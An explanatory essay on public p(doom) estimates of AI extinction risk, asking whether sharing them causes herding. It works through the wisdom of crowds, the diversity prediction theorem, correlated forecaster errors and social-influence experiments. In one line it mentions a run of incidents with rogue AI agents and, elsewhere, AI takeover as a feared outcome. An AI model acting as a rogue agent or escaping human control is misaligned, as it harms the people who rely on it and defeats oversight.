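# Herding and loss of independence when AI risk estimates are shared publicly

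## Public AI risk estimates and why their independence is in question

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. AI researchers, executives and journalists now regularly publish such figures, ranging from zero to above 99%. People reach them by judgment rather than by calculation from past cases, and most people who state one today have already seen somebody else's. This makes herding possible, where estimates move towards those already visible, whatever the cause. Where herding happens, a long list of similar figures can hold much less information than the same number of independent estimates.

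### What the number is meant to measure

The definition leaves much open, including which event is being estimated. Some speakers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). One person can give quite different probabilities for these outcomes. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), put the probability of an AI takeover at roughly 20%. He put the probability of a broader outcome, that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, at close to 50%.

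The time horizon matters just as much. A steady risk of 10% per decade from 2026 to 2100 would add up to about 54%, so two people who agree about the danger can give very different numbers. Some estimates are also conditional. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% in October 2026 on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone who accepted Irving's 50% and gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving this decade would put the risk from it over the decade at 10%.

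Even a well-specified number means different things to different people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that 10% may be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology; most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%.

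### From forum shorthand to the news

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum whose members discuss reasoning and, often, AI. For more than a decade, it was used mainly by that community and some AI researchers. It reached a wider audience in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google and warned about the technology. By December, the New York Times was describing p(doom) as a "morbid new statistic" sweeping Silicon Valley. Shendruk (2026) quotes that phrase in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and denies that p(doom) is a statistic at all.

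Most of the public first encountered the term p(doom) in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and gave his own estimate. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), a rebuttal of the scenario by the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, includes a copy of Hubinger's post that already shows 37.2 million views. Many people therefore learned what p(doom) was and saw a value for it at the same time. Anyone who surveys the public after that week will struggle to find respondents who have never seen an estimate.

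### Five published figures

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is at the bottom of the range. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported on September 21, 2026 that Huang had said "There is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports the claim as being about the world ending by 2030.

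On September 8, 2026, Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Two days later, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton had told the BBC a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Hinton added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

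Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has given an estimate among the highest. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a September 2025 article in The New York Times, opens with the reporter recalling their first meeting, at which Yudkowsky gave "a 99.5 percent chance" that AI would kill the reporter. That meeting took place before the article appeared, and the quoted remark has no deadline.

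People sometimes state their opinion of AI risk without giving a number. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). LeCun has a figure of below 0.01% on record, but it dates from April 2024. A list of published figures can therefore mix recent opinions with old ones.

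Copying also introduces errors. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's sentence correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" are easy to confuse. The headline on Forlini's interview applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article itself LeCun has zero concerns about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents. A reader who bases an estimate on one of these versions also adopts its error.

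### Why a list of estimates looks like a crowd

The estimates range from 0 to 99.5, and a reader with no way to tell who is right naturally wants to combine them. This relies on the wisdom of crowds, the idea that the average or median of many people's estimates is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates.

The classic example is a contest at a livestock fair in Plymouth in 1906, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards and published an analysis in *Nature* the following year. The median of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% off the actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

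No single visitor needed to be that accurate. Some guessed too high and others too low, and their mistakes largely cancelled around the middle value. But mistakes cancel only when they differ from person to person. Independence guarantees this, because it means that knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. Galton thought it relevant that no orator had influenced the guessers. If someone had chalked the first few guesses on a board beside the pen, later visitors might have started from those numbers. If the early guesses were 200 pounds too heavy, part of that error would then have remained in the median, however many people bought a card.

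People would like to average p(doom) estimates the way fairgoers' guesses of an ox's weight were averaged. No one has proven expertise in human extinction, but a security researcher, an economist and a chip designer may each know something relevant that the others don't, and an average would pool what they know. The fairgoers had no formula, only a look at the animal and some experience of meat, yet their average was accurate. Shendruk therefore goes a little too far in rejecting the whole exercise on the grounds that combining baseless numbers yields a single baseless number. For averaging to work, the estimators need some relevant evidence, and they must not all rely on the same person's interpretation of it.

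The five figures above also fall short of Galton's cards in a more basic way, because they don't all estimate the same thing. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, lists many such figures and cautions that their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary. If those differences are ignored and Hubinger's ">10%" and Hinton's remark are both read as 10%, the median of the five is 10%. The median rises to 17.5% if Hinton is excluded, on the theory that he was only agreeing with a number already in the news and so did not give an independent estimate.

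Hinton had been giving 10% to 20% in public since at least 2024, so his estimate cannot have come from that week's news, although Semafor described him as echoing Hubinger and the timing fits. The news may have affected which end of the range he named, or only which number the BBC asked about. Nothing in the published record shows whether it did, and the same uncertainty applies to most pairs of figures on any list of such estimates.

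### Why nobody can score the estimates

Dependence among the estimates would do less harm if events corrected them, as happens within days when a weather forecaster copies a bad colleague. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for measuring how well experts predict, held forecasters to account by tying each forecast to something measurable and waiting for the deadline. Harford drily calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

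A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, and even then the survivors learn little about its accuracy. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and an observer trusts them equally. The first has assigned survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. If humanity is still here after ten years, the observer's odds should shift toward the second forecaster by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. That takes them from 50–50 to about 53–47, a small change given that the two estimates differ a hundredfold. Only a forecast that extinction was almost certain by a specific date would clearly be proved wrong.

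In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary risk estimates rest on a reference class, a set of similar past events such as accidents among similar drivers, and that extinction from AI has no such class. In their view, proposed candidates such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that the fit of a reference class is always a matter of degree, but they think the fit is far worse for AI extinction than even for the unusual geopolitical events that Tetlock's forecasters predict.

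Superforecasters have outstanding records on short-range questions that have since resolved, so it seems reasonable to trust them more than most people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on those records for AI risk, because a forecaster could exaggerate rare disasters for an entire career and keep an excellent record. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they predict. One reports it faithfully, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Showing with 95% confidence that the faithful one is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score, the two usual ways of grading probabilities. It would take so many because the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even there the difference in score is tiny.

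The argument is strongest for very small probabilities. It leaves open whether a 30% estimate from a forecaster with a good record is better than a stranger's. The separate point that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something so different partly addresses that case.

Tetlock is now part of an effort to produce AI risk forecasts that can be scored. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, as Harford describes it, has AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes disasters of many sizes, beginning with a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths. The forecasts put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Losses at the lower end of the range can be observed, and may help forecasters estimate the risk of larger ones. Astronomers similarly infer the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but they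 have physics to connect the two. Nobody has a comparable law linking small AI accidents to extinction, so good scores on smaller disasters would be encouraging but would not show that forecasts of extinction are reliable.

### How estimates come to depend on one another

P(doom) estimates are not scored, so an error in them can persist, and it can enter without anyone copying a number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) describes how he formed his view. He had agreed to advise a new AI safety institute set up by a fellow mathematician, and felt obliged to think harder about extinction. At a conference dinner, a colleague gave him a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he finished within a day. He admits that he now finds it difficult to tell his own ideas from borrowed ones. If he published a p(doom),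 it would rest partly on the same evidence as Yudkowsky's, and neither of them could say how much the two overlapped.

Social motives can also make estimates less independent. Harford calls the sharing of p(doom) estimates a "ritual exchange", and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high number has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community. People who choose an estimate partly to belong to a group will tend to choose similar ones.

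Estimates can bunch together for several reasons, some of them sensible. Shared evidence can make two people err in the same direction because they read the same book or watched the same incident, even if neither hears the other's estimate. Learning from others happens when someone sees a colleague's estimate, infers that the colleague knows something, and adjusts their own estimate for that reason. In an informational cascade, people speak in turn, and each rationally follows the earlier choices and sets aside their own evidence, so later choices add no information. Anchoring pulls people towards a number they have seen by more than it is worth as evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect published medians to affect future forecasters in this way. Deference is a deliberate decision to give weight to other people's opinions. For example, Hinton's own impression of the danger is above 50%,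 but he states 10% to 20% after taking his colleagues' views into account.

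## How shared errors weaken an average

When estimates bunch together, their average may become more accurate, stay exactly as accurate, or become far less accurate, depending on why they bunched. A short calculation can distinguish these cases, but it requires three ideas that people often confuse when discussing crowds: independence, unbiasedness and diversity.

### Independence, unbiasedness and diversity

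An error is the gap between an estimate and the truth. For p(doom), the truth has to be something like the probability that ideal reasoning from the available evidence would give. It can't be the eventual outcome, because humanity either survives or doesn't. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, allow for such a standard, though they expect it to be more controversial than a plain fact such as a temperature. The examples below assume that a true value exists.

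Independence is a condition on errors. It requires only that, once the truth is known, one person's opinion doesn't help predict another's. Two good doctors who examine a patient separately will often reach the same diagnosis because the patient has the disease, so agreement alone doesn't show that one copied the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point about jurors. One competent juror's belief that the defendant is guilty is evidence of guilt, and so makes it more likely that another competent juror believes the same.

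Errors are unbiased if they have no overall tendency in one direction. Independent errors can still be biased. Suppose every visitor to Galton's fair had guessed alone, but people generally overestimate the weight of large animals by 5%. The guesses would have scattered around a value 5% too high, and more guesses would not have brought the average down. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), which reports an experiment in Zurich, therefore makes unbiased errors a condition for a wise crowd.

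An observer can distinguish bias from correlated errors over many questions. A biased group errs in the same direction every time, while the members of a group with correlated errors may together be too high on one question and too low on the next. The observer can't distinguish the two on a single question that nobody can score, such as p(doom).

Diversity is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean. Unlike the other two properties, it can be calculated without knowing the truth, but it is a poor guide to either of them. If a frightening news story adds 20 points to everyone's estimate, diversity stays the same although everyone shares an extra 20 points of error. A group of careful people with good evidence may have almost no diversity because their estimates are all nearly right.

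### The diversity prediction theorem

An exact relationship connects a group's diversity to its accuracy. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared collective error = average squared individual error − diversity

To derive it, let t be the truth, m the group's mean and x one person's estimate. That person's error, x − t, equals (x − m) + (m − t), and its square is

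(x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Averaging this over the whole group makes the middle term vanish, because the distances above the mean cancel the distances below it. The first term becomes the diversity, and the last is the squared collective error. Their sum is the average squared individual error, so subtracting the diversity from both sides gives the theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows that this result is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It holds for any list of numbers, even if everyone copied their number from one person.

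Suppose the true probability is 20% and four people estimate 5%, 10%, 30% and 55%. Their mean is 25%, so the squared collective error is 5², or 25. The individual errors are 15, 10, 10 and 35 points, and the average of their squares is 412.5. The estimates are 20, 15, 5 and 30 points from the mean, and the average of the squares of these distances, the diversity, is 387.5. As the theorem requires, 25 = 412.5 − 387.5.

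Because diversity is never negative, the mean's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of the individuals. This is a weaker result than the wisdom of crowds, because the mean can still be less accurate than most of the individuals. If the estimates had been 20%, 20%, 20% and 60%, the mean would have been 30%, and three of the four people would have been more accurate.

Page gives the example of seven analysts who predicted the order of the first dozen picks in the 2005 American football draft. The average of their squared errors was 137.3 and their diversity was 102.9, so the combined prediction had an error of 34.4, compared with 75 for the best single analyst. Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual accuracy.

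That conclusion is misleading as advice, because nobody can raise diversity while holding individual error fixed unless they use the true value to choose the new estimates. Romaniega objects that diversity and individual error depend on the same estimates, so changing one generally changes the other. In Romaniega's two-person example, diversity more than triples, but the squared collective error grows more than fortyfold. Page has written elsewhere that picking a team purely for its diversity makes little sense, so the two disagree mainly about how loosely one may state the theorem.

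For p(doom), diversity is the only one of the three quantities that anyone can calculate. The five published figures discussed earlier (0, 10, 10, 25 and 99.5) have a diversity of about 1,310. If they were all estimates of the same event, the average of their squared errors would be at least 1,310, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 36 points. At least some of the five would then be badly wrong, but their average could still be anywhere from exactly right to very wrong.

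A crowd's measured accuracy also depends on the scale used. Lorenz and colleagues note that the theorem applies equally to the logarithms of estimates. If two people say 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1%. Someone who measures error in factors of ten will therefore judge the same crowd differently from someone who measures it in percentage points.

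### What happens when people move

We can use the same four estimates to illustrate social influence. In each case below, everyone moves halfway from their original estimate to a number they can see. The true value is still 20%.

| Everyone moves halfway to | New estimates (%) | Mean (%) | Squared collective error | Diversity | Average squared individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original estimates) | 5, 10, 30, 55 | 25 | 25 | 387.5 | 412.5 |
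| The group's mean | 15, 17.5, 27.5, 40 | 25 | 25 | 96.875 | 121.875 |
| A published 10% | 7.5, 10, 20, 32.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 96.875 | 103.125 |
| A published 50% | 27.5, 30, 40, 52.5 | 37.5 | 306.25 | 96.875 | 403.125 |

Moving towards the group's own mean removes three quarters of the diversity but doesn't make the average less accurate. Individual error falls by the same amount as diversity, so the difference between them stays at 25. In *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, Mahjabin and Baten (2025) derive from the theorem the general rule that influence helps a crowd when it reduces individual error by more than it reduces diversity. In models where people give one another unequal weight, influence can also move the mean, making it more or less accurate.

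The published 10% improves the average even though it is further from the truth than the group's original mean, because it errs in the opposite direction. In this example, any published figure between 5% and 25% would reduce the collective error, and any figure outside that range would increase it.

The published 50% makes the squared error of the group's average about twelve times larger, even though the average squared individual error falls slightly. Two people were originally too low and two were too high, so their errors offset one another. Now all four are too high. Each person could reasonably feel no worse informed, but anyone relying on their average would be much worse off.

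Diversity is 96.875 in all three cases of influence, so an observer who saw only that the estimates had narrowed couldn't tell whether the average had improved. For p(doom), the average can't be checked against a known true value either. Influence damages an average when it shifts the estimates together in the wrong direction, and the narrowing that comes with this shift is a separate effect.

In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an error is shared. They put 600 people into groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Participants saw a thermometer reading and, from the second round on, their groupmates' previous estimates. In some groups, the software altered those estimates separately for each reader. In others, it altered an estimate before storing it, so several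 people could see the same wrong number. In both cases, the alterations were up to five units on a scale from 50 to 250.

Groups with errors in the common record spent more rounds tightly clustered around a wrong value. Their members didn't follow one another more strongly than people in the other groups did, but the same degree of influence did more harm because it acted on errors they had in common. A thermometer task differs greatly from forecasting extinction, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. A newspaper that misprints a published p(doom) can push thousands of estimates in the same direction, while a reader who misremembers it affects only one.

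### How many independent estimates a crowd contains

The theorem describes one set of estimates after the fact. Predicting how much a larger crowd would help requires a model of how errors arise. The simplest model assumes that errors are unbiased, that each has the same variance s² (one person's expected squared error), and that any two people's errors have the same correlation r. This correlation is 0 when one person's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 when everyone makes the same error.

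Squaring the sum of n people's errors produces n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth s² on average. It also produces n(n − 1) terms in which one person's error multiplies another's, each worth rs². Dividing the total by n² gives

variance of the mean = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second part shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first part, rs², stays the same. Any bias adds its square to the total, as in a formula from lecture slides by Page, and that doesn't shrink either.

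Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. In the equal-correlation model, that effective number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

When the errors of 100 people have a correlation of 0.3, their estimates are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones. If one person's typical error were 20 points, the mean of 100 independent estimates would typically be off by 2 points, but the mean of these correlated estimates would typically be off by 11. A million such estimates would still be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between errors.

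Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) therefore conclude in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that an additional correlated expert usually adds very little. In the example, a 101st person like the others would raise the effective number of forecasters by less than 0.001. An equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it by a full 1 if the average gave that person about 23% of the weight. A plain average would give them 1% and lose most of that gain.

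In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied a long-running survey of professional forecasters in the United States. They found that the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the formula, a panel of 40 such economists is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and between 1.5 and 1.7 on inflation. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five to ten people. They also proved that the same result holds when the correlations are unequal, if a suitable average of them is used.

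Nobody knows r for AI risk estimates. Economists' errors can be measured because decades of their forecasts can be compared with outcomes, but p(doom) is a single question with no outcome yet to check. Using the economists' figure for p(doom) would be a mistake, because part of their shared error comes from shocks that no one could have foreseen. Such shocks don't add to the error in p(doom) when that error is measured against the best reasoning from present evidence.

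Agreement among experts can't supply the missing number, because it may reflect shared knowledge as well as shared error. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) lists correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels on questions with known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict a panel's performance. Cooke's measures also showed only modest dependence, so the economists may be an unusually redundant crowd. The 3.3 therefore illustrates how quickly correlation can reduce a crowd's value, but the figure for p(doom) estimates could be much higher or lower.

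### Common evidence and influence

Broomell and Budescu attribute correlation between experts to common data, similar training, overlapping methods and open discussion of each other's views. The first three would lead AI researchers to make similar errors even if each worked alone.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how much shared errors matter for a jury whose members don't influence one another. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Each juror may reason well and still be misled, and adding more jurors doesn't help because they all examine the same hair. As the jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases, even a very large jury will be right only about 90% of the time.

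People who estimate P(doom) can make the same errors when they rely on the same few papers and incidents. Shared errors can also come from things other than evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine sunny weather making every juror more lenient, and an alarming week of news could similarly affect everyone who answers a survey.

Influence requires that one person's estimate affect another's. It often correlates their errors, but showing that people have seen each other's figures doesn't prove that it has. Estlund's *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* argues that the presence of opinion leaders doesn't by itself settle whether votes are statistically independent.

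Hiding other people's answers removes only the correlation that comes from influence. A typical error of 20 points for each of the 100 people is a variance of 400. Common evidence might account for 80 of that, a published figure for 40, and mistakes unique to each person for the remaining 280. Averaging would reduce the last part to 2.8 but leave the other two unchanged, so the mean would typically be off by about 11 points. If nobody had seen the published figure, and nothing else changed, the mean would be off by about 9. Recruiting more people with the same evidence could then barely improve the mean further. A larger improvement would require new evidence, or people who had learned about the subject in a different way.

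The two sources are hard to separate for p(doom), even in principle, because much of the evidence consists of other people's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which influenced Gowers, conveys both their reasons for expecting extinction and their confidence that it will happen. Hiding other respondents' answers from Gowers in a survey couldn't remove the book's effect on his estimate.

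## Experiments in which seeing others' answers narrows the crowd

In a laboratory, researchers can separate the effect of social influence from that of shared evidence by asking similar people the same question, with and without showing them one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues did this at ETH Zurich. Their participants saw only numbers, without arguments, yet their estimates still converged.

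### The Zurich experiment

The 144 participants, all students, were split into 12 sessions of 12 people. Each student sat in a closed cubicle and answered six factual questions about Switzerland. The researchers chose questions whose answers few people would know exactly but most could roughly guess.

Participants estimated each answer five times in a row under one of three conditions. In the control condition, they saw only their own previous estimate between rounds. In the average condition, they also saw the arithmetic mean of the group's 12 estimates from the previous round. In the full-information condition, they saw all 12 of those estimates and a chart of everyone's answers so far. Each session used each condition for two questions, and across the sessions each question appeared four times in each condition.

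An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, one within 20% earned 0.70, one within 40% earned 0.35, and anything further off earned nothing. Participants earned nothing extra for agreeing with the group or beating it, and they learned the right answer only after their fifth estimate. They therefore had good reason to move towards the others' estimates only if they expected this to bring them closer to the truth. But a few participants apparently entered absurdly high guesses for fun, to see how far they could move the average or the line on the chart. The researchers discarded four such guesses.

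### Which average represents the crowd

Lorenz and colleagues had to choose an average to represent the crowd before they could judge whether influence had damaged its wisdom. The first estimates were strongly skewed, with most of them low and a few enormous.

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometer | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
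| Length of the border with Italy (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. When the researchers averaged the logarithms of the estimates instead, the average was closer in 77.1% of cases. Converting that average back to an ordinary number gives the geometric mean, in which a guess ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out.

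Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an average after seeing the data lets researchers pick whichever one makes the crowd look most accurate. But other data support their choice. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* reports first estimates on 32 questions, and for 84% of the questions the logarithms of those estimates were consistent with a bell curve.

The crowd's wisdom showed in the geometric mean of its answers, but participants in the average condition saw the arithmetic mean because the researchers thought most people would struggle to understand a geometric one. The arithmetic mean was usually much larger.

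### Narrower, less central and more confident

Estimates converged in both conditions with feedback and hardly changed in the control condition. Diversity, measured on the logarithms of the estimates, fell sharply, while the collective error changed only slightly. Lorenz and colleagues call this loss of diversity without a significant gain in accuracy the social influence effect.

Some narrowing may have begun before anyone saw another person's answer. First estimates seemed to vary less in the feedback conditions than in the control condition, mainly on the crime questions. The researchers suggest that people who expected others to see their estimates may have avoided extreme ones.

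The second finding was the range reduction effect, in which the truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's estimates. It was measured with a wisdom-of-crowd indicator, which pairs the lowest estimate with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on, and counts the pairs that have the truth between them. Suppose the true value is 100 and six people estimate 40, 70, 90, 140, 150 and 170. The truth lies between the third and fourth estimates, so the indicator is 3, the highest possible for six people. If everyone then moves four fifths of the way to the group's mean of 110, the estimates become 96, 102, 106, 116, 118 and 122. Only the lowest is now below the truth, so the indicator falls to 1, although the mean is still 110. If the estimates had closed in a little further, all six would have been above 100 and the indicator would have been 0.

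With 12 people, the indicator can reach 6. In Zurich, it was about one unit lower with feedback than without, and it fell more when people saw the average than when they saw every answer. As the six-person example shows, the indicator can fall whenever estimates close in on an average that is somewhat wrong, even if nobody misleads the group.

The third finding was that participants' confidence rose substantially more in the feedback conditions than in the control condition. They rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after their first and fifth estimates, without seeing one another's ratings. Lorenz and colleagues regard the rise as a trap, because people took convergence as a sign of accuracy when the group as a whole had barely become more accurate.

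### Whether the participants were better off

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the participants' individual estimates had improved, and so had their earnings. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and said this was to be expected from the diversity prediction theorem, since diversity had fallen while the collective error had barely changed. In the example above, all six people end up closer to 100 than they began, and the typical individual error shrinks from about 48 to about 14.

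Later evidence supports Farrell. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an online experiment in which groups of six judged proportions. The median individual error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after people saw others' answers, and then to 9.8. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalyzed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the Zurich experiment. Estimates moved closer together in 90% of the trials. When people exchanged numbers on equal terms, those who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose average became less accurate.

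The improvement also suggests that participants' greater confidence in their own estimates was at least partly justified. Rauhut and colleagues reply that participants rated their confidence before learning what they had earned, so success couldn't have reassured them. But participants could realize without seeing their earnings that moving towards 11 other people's guesses would probably help.

The reply is more convincing about people outside the group. Someone who treats the six final estimates in the example as independent would calculate a standard error of about 4, compared with about 21 for the original estimates. The standard error is the usual measure of how far an average is likely to be off. The average is 10 too high in both cases, but only the final estimates make the true value look implausible. Rauhut and colleagues describe the result as "collective tunnel vision". The group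 gives a more misleading impression of how much it knows, even though each member may be a better adviser than before.

### Where the crowd starts

The collective error in Zurich fell slightly, especially in the average condition, and some of the significance tests supported the decline. Some later papers report an increase, including *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012), although the model in that paper helps explain the decline.

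In the model, social influence pulls each person towards the group's arithmetic mean, and individual conviction pulls them back towards their own first estimate. Apart from small random changes, everyone settles where the two balance:

final estimate = (a × group mean + b × own first estimate)/(a + b)

Here, a is the strength of social influence and b is the strength of conviction. If they are equal, everyone ends up halfway between their first estimate and the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean does not change, but in a skewed crowd the geometric mean rises because most people start below the arithmetic mean and move up.

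If three people estimate 10, 100 and 1,000, their arithmetic mean is 370 and their geometric mean is 100. Suppose each then moves halfway to 370 without learning anything new about the subject. The estimates become 190, 235 and 685, and the geometric mean rises to about 313. If the truth is 300, this makes a crowd that was too low by a factor of three almost exactly right, but if the truth is 100, it makes a crowd that was exactly right about three times too high.

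Mavrodiev and colleagues simulated crowds with three different starting points. When the crowd's geometric mean began about 59% below the truth, social influence improved accuracy at almost any strength. When it began about 10% below, moderate influence improved accuracy, but strong influence pushed the crowd past the truth and left it less accurate than before. When it began about 15% above, any influence reduced accuracy. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer later derived the same pattern mathematically in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (2020).

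The table of first estimates shows that the geometric mean in Zurich was below the truth on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%, so the inflated number on the screen pulled the crowd in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues give the same explanation for the small improvement and warn that other questions might produce a different result. If people had tended to guess too high on the six questions, seeing an inflated number could have made the crowd less accurate. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that participants learned anything from one another.

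The model's main assumption fits the Zurich data well. In *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013) found that people who saw the average revised their estimates more when they were further from it. The relationship was roughly linear on all six questions. The model also assumes that everyone has equally strong conviction. If well-informed people revise their estimates less than others do, a crowd can do better than the model predicts.

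### Later experiments

In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) ran a similar experiment without the misleading average. They asked 216 people, in groups of 12, to estimate 42 quantities, such as the number of marbles in a jar or stars in the Milky Way. After making a private estimate, each person saw between one and 11 of the others' estimates, either as a list or as a geometric mean, and then answered again.

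The estimates narrowed again, and individual accuracy improved substantially. Collective accuracy improved only marginally when people saw a list and not at all when they saw the geometric mean. This fits the explanation for the Zurich result, in which the slight gain came from the inflated average and should disappear without it. The marginal gain from lists had a similar cause. People gave more weight to estimates above their own than to those below, which shifted the crowd in the right direction because people tend to underestimate such quantities.

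People also followed an average more closely than the estimates behind it. Jayles and colleagues calculated that when many estimates were shared, people who changed their answers would move about 55% of the way to an average, measured on a logarithmic scale. They would move only 45% of the way to the center of the estimates if shown a sorted list, and 38% if the list was unsorted. The researchers suggest that a list makes readers more cautious by showing how much people disagree. If the same holds for AI risk, a headline that gives only a survey's median p(doom) would shift readers' estimates more than a chart of every answer would.

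In both experiments, everyone gave a first estimate before seeing anyone else's. People who publish a p(doom) seldom do this, and their situation is closer to that of participants in the online experiment reported in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019). The experiment collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions from 1,707 people, who answered one after another. Some people saw no earlier answers. Others saw the last three answers, three answers from the most confident respondents, or the consensus so far, which was the running median for numerical questions and the most popular choices for multiple-choice ones.

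Only seeing the consensus made the crowd perform significantly worse. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd's most popular answer was then right 67% of the time, compared with 72% when people saw no one else's answers. The result for numerical questions depends on the measure. The crowd's median beat 63% of individuals instead of 66%, but its average relative error was slightly smaller, at 0.19 instead of 0.22. The evidence that seeing the consensus does harm is therefore much clearer for multiple-choice questions than for numerical ones, and p(doom) questions are more like the numerical ones.

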